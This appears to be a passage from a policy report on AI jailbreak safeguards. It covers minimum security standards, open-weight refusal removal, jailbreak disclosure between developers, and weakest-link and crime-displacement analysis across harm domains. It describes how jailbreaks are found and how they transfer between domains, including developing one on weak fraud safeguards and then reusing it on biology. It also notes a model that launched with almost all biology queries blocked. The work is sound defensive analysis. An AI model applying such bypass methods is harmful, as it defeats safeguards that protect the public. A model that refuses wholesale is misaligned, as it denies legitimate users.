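*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when buying AI systems, concentrate limited testing budgets on models and domains that do badly, and use the standard as a common reference in international talks. Procurement looks the most practical of the three, because a government can set conditions for its own purchases without passing a law that covers every developer.

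#### A minimum doesn't bind open-weight releases

A hosted model that fails the test can pass a month later if its developer adds a filter, but an open-weight model that passes at release might have no safeguards a week later because someone has removed its refusals. A minimum for hosted models also doesn't stop attackers from getting any ability that an open-weight model already gives them.

A common minimum for safeguards can protect the lead that hosted models have over open-weight models. If open-weight models are six months behind in a domain, strong safeguards on every hosted model would keep the newest abilities away from most attackers for about six months. If even one frontier developer has weak safeguards, attackers don't have to wait. The minimum is therefore most useful in domains where the lag is long and the newest abilities provide a lot of uplift.

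For open-weight models, a useful minimum would have to limit what the model can do as well as what it agrees to do. Moonshot reportedly tried something like this by reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber ability before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders couldn't check the company's figures until it published the weights.

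It isn't clear how long that reduction would last if someone else trained the model further. An attacker may not need to reverse it, because the weights of Kimi K3, which did help with exploit development, are already public. Restricting a new release does little until the new model is clearly more useful to attackers than the old one.

Removing dangerous knowledge earlier may work better. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, is optimistic about filtering the training data and about GRAM, a technique that concentrates expert-level knowledge in one part of a model. In principle, a developer could then leave that part out of the public version. Removing knowledge about pathogens seems easier than removing knowledge about hacking, since a model that can't reason about software vulnerabilities will probably be worse at ordinary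 programming.

#### Developers may teach to the test

A developer could train its filters on the 67 techniques, pass the standard and remain just as exposed to new attacks. The static format makes this easier, because the attacks don't change in response to a new defence.

FAR.AI's design reduces this risk. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so a developer can't simply memorise the ones in the test. FAR.AI also withholds details of the successful jailbreaks from the public report, keeps some attacks back, and plans to revise the standard. But it gives developers the unredacted report so that they can repair their models. A developer's score on those attacks then becomes a poor measure of its general protection, so a fair retest needs attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

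Even a developer that defended only against the attacks in the test would do some good. The old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already public, and blocking it would have forced attackers to spend more than 15 minutes. But buyers or regulators may mistake a pass for proof of security.

Public contests can supply new attacks. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect jailbreaks that participants adapt to each model, and keeps its benchmark requests private so they don't end up in training data. A standard could require both a static test, which is cheap and easy to repeat, and a smaller adaptive test that changes every time.

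#### The standard doesn't count false refusals

Version 1.0 measures whether attacks succeed, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would pass the chemical part. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and a developer under pressure to pass could do the same in every domain, which would block legitimate users' questions too.

SecureBio's benchmark shows one way to prevent this. It scores how often a model refuses hazardous prompts and, separately, how often it answers harmless ones. It also separates the few topics that SecureBio considers too dangerous for general access from those that verified researchers should be able to discuss. A minimum standard could limit false refusals in each domain, which would make it harder to pass by blocking a whole subject.

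### Sharing jailbreaks between developers

A minimum standard goes out of date unless developers learn about new attacks. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a report that reaches only one company leaves the others exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that current disclosure arrangements often prevent reports from reaching even one company.

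They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a jailbreak method. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case reported by someone arguing for reform, but it is a serious failure if xAI took no action.

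The rules also differ between harm domains at the same company. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme for CBRN jailbreaks must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak on Fable 5 without such an agreement and tell other affected developers, though Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider CBRN jailbreaks at least as serious, so they attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. Secrecy may be easier to justify for a biological jailbreak because a leak could do more damage, but that isn't a reason to withhold the jailbreak from another developer whose model has the same weakness.

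#### Legal and commercial obstacles

Non-disclosure agreements are the most direct legal obstacle. OpenAI's bounty programme has one too, and neither company's agreement clearly allows a researcher to report the same jailbreak to a second developer. Researchers outside these programmes face a different risk, because looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use, and the legal protections companies offer for reporting ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

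Developers may also fear lawsuits. If a company acknowledges a report and someone later uses that jailbreak to cause harm, the record could help show that the company was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this gives companies a reason to ignore reports. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm involving frontier AI, but later withdrew its support. However, OpenAI is one of the two companies that accept reports, so fear of liability can't be the whole explanation.

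The commercial obstacle is companies' concern for their reputations. They like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and they usually grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A low grade spares them embarrassment and the cost of an urgent repair. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which would make such grades easier to compare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want equivalent scales for other catastrophic risks.

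#### What sharing could look like

The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The public doesn't know how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish this. They also want developers to share the training data for their safeguards. That could help more than sharing individual jailbreaks, because a filter trained on many examples may stop attacks that nobody has reported yet.

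In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the flaws before researchers could publish their findings, and would fund the researchers' rewards. They base this on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, but developers can choose whether to respond.

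Software vulnerabilities are an imperfect precedent. A software company can usually correct the faulty code, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, as the UK institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest. A clearinghouse would therefore need to check whether a fix also stops close variants of the reported attack.

A waiting period before publication gives the developer of an open-weight model time to fix only the version it hosts. It can still use the report when it trains its next model. The jailbreak that carried over to V4-Pro was already on social media, so DeepSeek could have learned of it without a clearinghouse.

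## When the weakest harm domain decides the risk

A model is only as safe as its weakest harm domain if attackers can see which domain is weakest, don't care which kind of harm they cause, and can easily switch between domains. Few attackers meet all three conditions. Even against those who do, strengthening only the weakest domain can increase the expected harm, because they may switch to a deadlier one.

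### Minimum, sum and maximum

The theory of weakest links comes from the economics of shared goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways in which people's separate contributions can combine into something everyone shares. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the comparison to computer systems. If x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of two defenders, the security of the whole system could depend on any of these:

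- weakest link: min(x₁, x₂)
- total effort: x₁ + x₂
- best shot: max(x₁, x₂)

Varian illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. If attackers climb the wall at its lowest point, only the minimum counts. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the sum counts. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, the maximum counts.

The same formulas apply with harm domains in place of defenders. Suppose experts need 300 minutes to break a model's safeguards in biology, 60 in cybersecurity and 10 in fraud, and the developer can add 60 minutes to one domain.

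| | Weakest link | Total effort | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 370 | 300 |
| 60 minutes added to biology | 10 | 430 | 360 |
| 60 minutes added to fraud | 60 | 430 | 300 |

Under the weakest-link formula, the work on biology achieves nothing. Under the best-shot formula, the work on fraud achieves nothing.

Total effort is the natural choice when each domain has its own attackers, who stay there whatever happens elsewhere. But adding up minutes treats a minute of protection against fraud as equal to a minute of protection against a pandemic. A more useful sum is:

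expected harm = the total, over all domains, of attempts × success chance × harm per success

Best shot applies when a plan needs help from several domains. Someone who needs help with both breaking into a laboratory's network and advanced biology must defeat both sets of safeguards, so the stronger set may stop the plan.

The weakest-link formula fits most pairs of harm domains poorly, because breaking one doesn't break the other. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* treats a closer match as a separate case, the "weakest target" game, in which the attacker hits whoever has the least protection and everyone else escapes. The damage depends on which target is weakest as well as on how weak it is. A model whose weakest domain is fraud is much safer than one whose weakest domain is biology, even if the safeguards in both domains take ten minutes to break.

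### Finding the weakest link by being attacked

Defenders often don't know which link is weakest. Böhme and Moore (2010) model this as an "iterated weakest link". In their model, a defender has only a rough idea of what each possible attack would cost the attacker. In every round, the defender chooses which attacks to block. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The defender learns from each attack and can block it in the next round.

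Their numerical example has 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, each one after that costs $1,000 more than the one before, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If the defender knows all the costs, the best strategy is to block the 11 cheapest attacks. The twelfth would cost $26,000, more than the $25,000 at stake, so the attacker gives up and the remaining 14 attacks need no defence.

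Uncertainty changes the best strategy:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, if the defender has one chance | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can respond later tolerates more attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. So it can be sensible to leave some weak links alone until somebody attacks them.

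Böhme and Moore give a real example from payment cards. When British banks began to require PINs in shops, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. The banks had expected some of this shift but not how quickly fraudsters would adapt.

For some kinds of fraud, a developer could reasonably watch for abuse and build a filter where it appears. This strategy is much harder to justify for biology. Every attack in the example causes the same modest loss, whereas the first successful biological attack could be the catastrophe that the safeguards exist to prevent. The calculation also counts only the defender's own losses, as Böhme and Moore point out, and most victims of AI misuse are outsiders. Red-teaming is a way to find out where filters are needed before anyone is harmed.

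### Attackers who choose between unequal targets

Research on terrorism deals with targets that differ in value. In Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, a defender protects several targets, and then an attacker who can see the defences chooses one. The attacker picks the target with the highest value of:

aᵢ × pᵢ

Here aᵢ is what a success against target i is worth to the attacker, and pᵢ is the chance of success. The defender controls pᵢ through spending but can only guess at aᵢ. If the attack succeeds, the defender loses dᵢ, which may be quite different from aᵢ. Bier notes that the targets can also be types of attack, such as nuclear and biological attacks on the same city, so the analysis applies fairly directly to harm domains.

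When the defender strengthens one target, an attack on the others becomes more likely. A target can therefore be "too secure" if protecting it further sends the attacker to a target where the damage is greater. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, show that the defender sometimes does best to leave a target undefended, or to refuse even free additional protection for it.

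For a similar game, *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) finds that the defender should make the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently. If several targets end up equally attractive, the attacker in Powell's solution strikes the one that hurts the defender least. This tie-break favors the defender, but the defender can bring about the same choice by leaving the least damaging target very slightly more attractive than the rest.

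The best way to allocate defensive resources depends on whether the attacker can respond. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares defence against chance with defence against an adversary. It finds that resources should be concentrated where they have the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread to limit the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites when it is an adversary. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk.

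Bier also finds that when each target has its own defender, the defenders together spend more than a single defender would, because each gains by pushing the attacker towards somebody else. Some of that spending only moves the risk around. A company can have the same problem if its biology and cybersecurity teams each have their own target and nobody is responsible for where blocked attackers go next.

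Among AI developers, though, the obvious problem is weak safeguards, not excessive ones. A likely reason is that Bier's defenders suffer the damage themselves, while a jailbroken model mostly harms people other than its developer.

### When would an attacker go to the weakest domain?

Bier assumes that attackers see the defences perfectly. People using a chatbot see much less. They can tell which plain requests it refuses, but they can't infer much from a refusal about how long a jailbreak would take. Skilled attackers can run their own tests, and others can read forums or published results, so the differences between domains are partly visible and probably become more visible as a model ages.

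It isn't obvious that a developer should hide how well it protects each domain. Bier finds that a defender who has allocated resources well should announce it, since attackers then avoid the most valuable targets or give up. A defender who has left a valuable target exposed has more reason to keep quiet. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a defender who alone knows which sites are vulnerable. Spending more on a weak site can protect it but can also reveal the weakness. In the same way, a developer that suddenly tightens its explosives filter might draw attention to explosives.

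For the weakest domain to decide the risk, the attacker must also be willing to accept any domain. Harm domains are mostly categories of method and subject, so a person with one goal can consider several of them. Someone who wants to ruin a particular company might use malware, forged documents or a bomb, but would still have no use for help with tax fraud.

Finally, attackers have to be able to switch domains easily. Moving from a fraud script to a phishing email takes minutes, but moving from explosives to biology means learning a new field and getting different materials and equipment, most of which a chatbot can't supply. AI may still make the learning easier, so a capable model could make attackers more flexible than they used to be.

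### Attackers with a fixed goal

For attackers with a specific goal, the weakest domain matters only if it is the one they need. Someone who wants to harass a former partner gains nothing from weak safeguards on chemical weapons, and a spy who wants one company's designs won't switch to investment fraud because the model helps with it more readily.

When attackers stay in one harm domain, the total harm they cause is the sum of the harm in each domain, so each improvement in safeguards counts on its own. In the comparison of chance and strategic risks by Golany and colleagues, these attackers are closer to chance. Stronger safeguards in one domain won't push them into another, though they may switch to another model.

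The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, described earlier, is easiest to apply to attackers like these. It analyses one pathway to harm at a time. It counts an attempt when a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on that pathway, and it allows for differences in how long novices persist. Someone who gives up after a week and turns to a different weapon is therefore not counted. That is a real reduction in risk if the attacker had a fixed goal, but otherwise a separate calculation for the other weapon should include that person.

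### Attackers who want casualties by any means

The claim that the weakest domain decides the risk is most plausible for someone who wants to kill people and doesn't care how. But this attacker will consider how many people each method could kill and how hard it is, as well as how easily the model helps. A simple way to represent the choice is:

payoff = harm × success chance − cost

Suppose the attacker values harm exactly as much as the defender fears it and measures costs in the same units. The following numbers are invented.

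| Harm domain | Harm if successful | Success chance | Cost | Payoff | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Biological | 100 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Chemical | 40 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The attacker chooses explosives, which have the highest payoff, and the expected harm is 2.0. Explosives are also the domain where an attack is most likely to succeed, so a developer following the weakest-link principle would start there.

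Suppose a safeguard halves the attacker's chance of success with explosives to 0.10. The payoff from explosives falls to 0.5, so the attacker turns to biology, and expected harm rises from 2.0 to 3.0. A red team testing explosives would still report a large improvement, because the safeguard worked as intended in that domain.

The result changes if the developer also strengthens biology, reducing the success chance there from 0.03 to 0.01:

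| Domains strengthened | Payoff: explosives | Payoff: biological | Payoff: chemical | Attacker's choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Explosives | 2.0 |
| Explosives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Biological | 3.0 |
| Biological | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.6 | Explosives | 2.0 |
| Explosives and biological | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.6 | Chemical | 1.6 |
| All three (chemical success 0.02) | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | Explosives | 1.0 |

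Strengthening the biology safeguards alone makes no difference, because this attacker wasn't going to use biology. Doing so becomes valuable once the explosives safeguards are stronger, because it then blocks the most harmful alternative. A company that judged the two projects separately would reject the biology project as useless and the explosives project as harmful, although together they reduce expected harm by a fifth.

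The amount of protection also matters. If biology is unchanged, reducing the success chance for explosives from 0.20 to just above 0.15 keeps the attacker on explosives and lowers expected harm to about 1.5. Below 0.15, explosives become what Bier calls a "too secure" target, and the attacker switches to biology, which raises expected harm to 3.0. A developer would be reckless to aim for the 0.15 threshold, because nobody knows an attacker's payoffs precisely enough. It is safer to strengthen safeguards against the most harmful alternatives first, or at the same time.

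#### How fragile is the result?

Small changes to the numbers can reverse this result. If a biological attack cost the attacker 2.5 instead of 2.0, its payoff would be 0.5, and the attacker blocked from explosives would choose chemical weapons instead. Expected harm would then fall from 2.0 to 1.6. Real attackers may misjudge their chances by far more than this, and many would prefer a method they already understand.

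Attackers also differ. Suppose that, after the explosives safeguard improves, some people switch to biology and the rest continue with explosives. The expected harm is 3.0 for each person who switches and 1.0 for each who stays, so the stronger safeguard reduces total harm as long as fewer than half switch. Studies of crime and terrorism give some idea of how often blocked offenders switch, but not of how often they would switch from explosives to biology.

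A safeguard also can't lower an attacker's chance of success below what they could achieve with books, search engines and other models. If explosives instructions are easy to find elsewhere, a better filter might reduce the chance only from 0.20 to 0.19. The attacker would stay with explosives, and the filter would do little good or harm. The danger of pushing someone from explosives to biology is greatest when the model provides a lot of uplift in both domains and the developer restricts only one.

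Bier also lets the attacker give up, which happens unless an attack has a higher payoff than what the attacker could gain by doing something else. If that alternative is worth zero, the attacker in the example gives up once the success chance is below 0.05 for explosives, 0.02 for biology and 0.025 for chemical weapons. If the alternative is worth more, the attacker gives up at higher success chances.

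The payoff formula leaves out some motives. Bier mentions hackers who enjoy breaking into the best-protected systems, and terrorists who may get more publicity from hitting a guarded target. For them, a stronger safeguard could make a domain more attractive. This seems more relevant to people who post jailbreaks for prestige than to people planning an attack, but attackers can still use the posted jailbreaks.

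### Attackers who want money

The weakest-link principle may not predict what fraudsters do, even those willing to commit several kinds of crime. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that if attackers always exploited the weakest link, most internet users would suffer harm every year, since most have poor security. In fact, most users are not harmed in a given year. A criminal attacking people in large numbers needs to profit on average, and many weaknesses cost more to exploit than they bring in. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs more than the information is worth.

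Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the condition as:

average gain − cost > 0

The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Either step can be the real obstacle. If one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile victim and an attacker needs one in 20 attempts to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Stolen bank passwords are cheap because banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money first. A network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

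The domain where a model's safeguards are weakest may attract few criminals if the model's help there doesn't remove their main obstacle. An easily obtained phishing email is of little use to someone who can't get the money out. Herley limits this argument to people who want money, so it doesn't cover attackers who would accept a financial loss to cause casualties.

AI could weaken the argument even for financially motivated attacks. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets, from attacks that require work on each target. Researching victims individually has traditionally fallen into the second group. Suppose a personalised message takes $10 of labour and one recipient in 1,000 pays $2,000. Each message then brings in $2 on average, so the criminal loses $8 per message. If a model can do the work for 10 cents, the criminal makes $1.90 per message.

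In this example, safeguards that impose recurring costs can deter the attacker more than those that raise the one-time cost of finding a jailbreak. A jailbreak that costs $500 to find adds only 5 cents per message if the criminal sends 10,000 messages, so even a large increase in that cost may not stop the fraud. Closing accounts and blocking reused jailbreaks make the criminal pay repeatedly. If those costs average $2 per message, the fraud is no longer profitable, even though every safeguard can still be broken. Herley similarly recommends adding small per-use charges to make scalable attacks unscalable.

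Varian's analysis of adversaries supports the same conclusion. If protection takes little effort relative to what the defender could lose, and attacking takes a lot relative to what the attacker could gain, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough protection to deter further attacks. If the ratios are reversed, the defender has to put in as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

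Money-seeking attackers switch when a crime stops paying, as the payment-card example shows, but only to other profitable crimes. Fraud, phishing and ransomware may form a group within which attackers move to the most profitable option, while biological weapons are outside it. To predict which crime attackers will choose, a developer should compare how profitable each one is with safeguards in place, not just how long each safeguard takes to jailbreak.

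### When one jailbreak opens several domains

The discussion so far has assumed that a jailbreak in one domain leaves the others intact. If the same jailbreak works in several domains, the easiest one to break can determine how well all of them are protected. This also affects attackers with a fixed goal, since someone who cares only about biology could develop a jailbreak on fraud questions, where that is easier, and then use it on biology.

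Even a small chance that a jailbreak also works in biology would make that detour worthwhile. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find a jailbreak in the weak domain and five hours in biology. If each of the weak-domain jailbreaks has an independent 5% chance of working in biology, an attacker needs 20 of them on average, which takes 200 minutes rather than 300. The detour is faster whenever the chance is above about 3.3%, ignoring the time needed to try each jailbreak in biology.

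The UK AI Security Institute's timings suggest that its unnamed model didn't have all the same weaknesses in every domain. If the ten-minute jailbreak had also worked in biology, the experts wouldn't have needed five hours there. Timm and colleagues likewise found that most universal jailbreaks from their random search worked in only one domain.

Harm domains are more likely to share weaknesses in models that rely on refusal training alone, though models differ widely. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested whether jailbreaks made for one request also worked on unrelated ones. On one small open-weight model, they did 51.3% of the time, and they often worked better in another harm category than in their own. On two other small models, fewer than 1% worked on unrelated requests. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that, in two families of open-weight models, undoing the safeguards in one harm category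 undid them in nearly all the others. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied with almost all requests in every domain, which fits the same pattern.

A shared weakness can also be easier to repair. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), researchers fitted a defence to one harm category at a time, such as financial harm or self-harm, on an older model that reads images as well as text. Each version came within 1.8 percentage points of the general defence on the four categories it hadn't seen. *AnchorRep* describes a defence that reduced the 51.3% figure to 1.8%, with similar results in all categories. These were small research models, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

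Separate classifiers make safeguards in different domains less likely to fail together. A jailbreak that defeats refusal training in every domain still has to get past the biology classifier before it yields anything in biology. But a classifier for one domain leaves the others exposed and can push a flexible attacker toward them.

Improvements to shared layers have less of that drawback. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) considers spending on border defence or intelligence, which can protect every site at once. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are better refusal training, identity checks and account bans. In the payoff example, halving the success chance in all three domains leaves explosives as the attacker's best option but reduces expected harm from 2.0 to 1.0. Identity checks that add the same cost to every kind of attack don't change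 the attacker's order of preference, but an added cost above 1.5 makes every option a loss. Shared layers can still push attackers to another company's model.

A red team can easily check whether domains share weaknesses by trying every jailbreak it finds in a weak domain on the strong ones. If some of the jailbreaks work there, time spent on the weak domain also helps protect biology, and the ten-minute result suggests that biology is vulnerable too.

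## What research on crime and terrorism says about blocked offenders

Strengthening the safeguards in one harm domain can backfire if many blocked attackers move to a deadlier one, and there is little direct evidence on how many would. Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, because the standard objection to locks, cameras and police patrols is that they only displace crime. Most reviews find that these measures prevent more crime than they displace. The clearest exceptions are cases where offenders could easily switch to a close substitute, and switching from one AI model to another may be such a case.

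### Types of displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police, lists five types of displacement: spatial (another place), temporal (another time), target (a different kind of victim or object), tactical (a different method) and offence (another kind of crime).

If police arrest a drug dealer and somebody else takes over the corner, that is offender replacement, not displacement, because the original dealer didn't move.

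Displacement can still leave people better off. It is benign if robbers turn to petty theft, or if a project prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 in another. It is malign if offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims. An attacker who switched from explosives to biological weapons would be an extreme example.

Diffusion of benefits can happen in two ways. Offenders may overestimate how far a new measure reaches and stay away from places it doesn't cover, or they may decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the extra effort. For example, a project against shop burglary might also reduce shoplifting.

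### How often offenders move

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or object so that crime becomes harder or less rewarding. They found 102 evaluations with some evidence about displacement or diffusion. Many of these looked for more than one type. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the same police guide, breaks down 572 examinations:

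| Type | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

At least 274 of the examinations found neither. The percentages are shares of examinations, so the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of blocked offenders went elsewhere. An examination counts once whether 5% or 95% of the crime moved.

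For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that the project prevented with the crime that moved to other places. On average, the projects prevented more crime than moved elsewhere, so they still reduced crime overall.

Displacement and diffusion look equally common overall only because nearly half the examinations were about geography, where diffusion was more common. In the other four types, researchers found displacement in 84 of 300 examinations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). These four types are more relevant to AI, where an attacker's location makes little difference. But researchers may have looked for them mainly where they already suspected them, which would make these rates too high for crime prevention in general.

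Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Step 12*, from the Center's manual for crime analysts, describes a Dutch review of 55 studies that found no displacement in 22 and only partial displacement in the other 33. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 studies of policing focused on particular areas. Sixteen had enough data to combine and to compare the change in crime nearby with the change in the targeted area. Crime fell in the targeted areas, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Johnson and colleagues updated the review of situational measures in 2012 and found that the benefits were just as likely to spread to nearby areas as crime was to move there.

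Researchers also looked for switching between kinds of crime in 383 zones around the neighbourhoods in the New Deal for Communities, a large British programme. They found diffusion to other offences in 21% to 25% of the zones and displacement to other offences in at most 5%. That is a much better result than the one in the table's offence row, but it comes from a broad community development programme rather than a measure that blocked one specific crime.

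The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. For the police guide, two reviewers recorded whether each study's evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion (*Appendix A*). Many studies had designs too weak to establish either, and a few gave no data to support what they reported.

### Cases where offenders did move

#### Steering locks

Car makers in Britain agreed with the government to fit steering-column locks to new models from 1970 and to all new cars from 1971. Mayhew, Clarke and Hough studied the effect in London in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (1980). According to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994), new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles in the British sample in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but older cars' risk of theft nearly doubled.

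*Step 49* of the analysts' manual describes the overall theft rate as roughly constant and calls this one of the few documented cases where displacement cancelled most of the gains. Webb's national figures look worse, with 42% more vehicle thefts in 1973 than in 1969. The number of vehicles grew by only about 2.5% a year, which can't explain most of that increase. Some of the increase might have happened without the locks, but the figures can't show how much.

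West Germany had much better results with the same device. Its law required steering locks on every car by mid-1962, including those already on the road. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% lower than in 1960. Some thieves seem to have turned to mopeds, but few cars without steering locks were left to steal. In London, 63% of cars still had no steering lock in 1973.

The British locks eventually seem to have helped too. After 1980, when most cars had them, car theft grew much more slowly than theft from cars. The share of stolen cars that were never recovered also grew. Webb takes this growing share as a sign that the locks deterred people who wanted a car for the evening more than they deterred professionals who meant to sell it.

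Thieves were much less willing to switch when the alternative was less similar. Germany began enforcing helmet laws for motorcyclists in 1980, which made thieves without helmets easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 50,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000. Even if all the additional car thefts were displaced motorcycle thefts, they would account for only 6% of the fall. Bicycle thefts rose for a few years but ended below their 1980 level.

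#### Payment cards

The introduction of chip-and-PIN cards, which Böhme and Moore use as an example of attackers finding the next weakest link, produced several kinds of displacement at once. Electronic Payments International published the British losses, in millions of pounds:

| Kind of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 |
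| Card not present (online, phone or post) | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 |

A PIN makes a stolen card harder to use in a shop, and losses from stolen cards fell by more than half. But a PIN does little to protect purchases made without the card, and losses from those more than doubled. Counterfeiting fell at first but then recovered, partly because criminals could use copied cards in countries that hadn't adopted the new system. According to *UK card fraud on the rise*, a report on the banking industry's figures, fraud abroad on British cards rose 126% in a year.

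Finch (2011), in *Strategies of Adaptation and Diversification*, interviewed fraudsters in 2004 and again in 2009. She suggests that fraud that doesn't need a PIN rose because fraudsters found new ways around the PIN system. Displacement probably explains only part of the rise, because annual losses from purchases made without the card grew by £178 million, about three times the fall in losses from stolen cards, and online shopping was growing quickly in those years.

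#### Metal detectors and terrorism

Hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to examine whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack. They used a vector autoregression, a model in which the number of attacks of each type can depend on recent numbers of every type. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Stronger defences at embassies reduced attacks in which terrorists seized a building and held hostages, but assassinations increased in the long run.

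The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijacking to other complex attacks, such as kidnapping, as one-for-one. That would be much more displacement than most crime studies find. Kidnapping may have been a close substitute because, like hijacking, it gives a group hostages to bargain with.

Some of the displacement may have been malign. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that terrorists who attacked people instead of buildings may have carried out fewer attacks but caused greater human harm. Enders and Sandler also found that incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors, a benefit beyond the measure's target.

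This evidence warrants more caution than the car-theft figures because terrorist attacks are rare and many other things changed between 1968 and 1988. In a summary of a systematic review, Public Safety Canada notes an almost complete lack of high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. According to the review, metal detectors reduce hijackings, but a shift to other attacks is only a possibility.

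### When police close an online service

Online markets are a closer comparison for AI, because customers can switch to a competing service without travelling or learning much. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against "booters", websites that knock other people's sites or internet connections offline for a few dollars a month. Most booter customers have little technical skill.

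In December 2022, the FBI and its partners seized the websites of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the decline.

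Police seized 11 more booters in May 2023. All of them returned, and Vu and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of attacks. Operators had become quicker at setting up new sites, and the least committed had probably already left.

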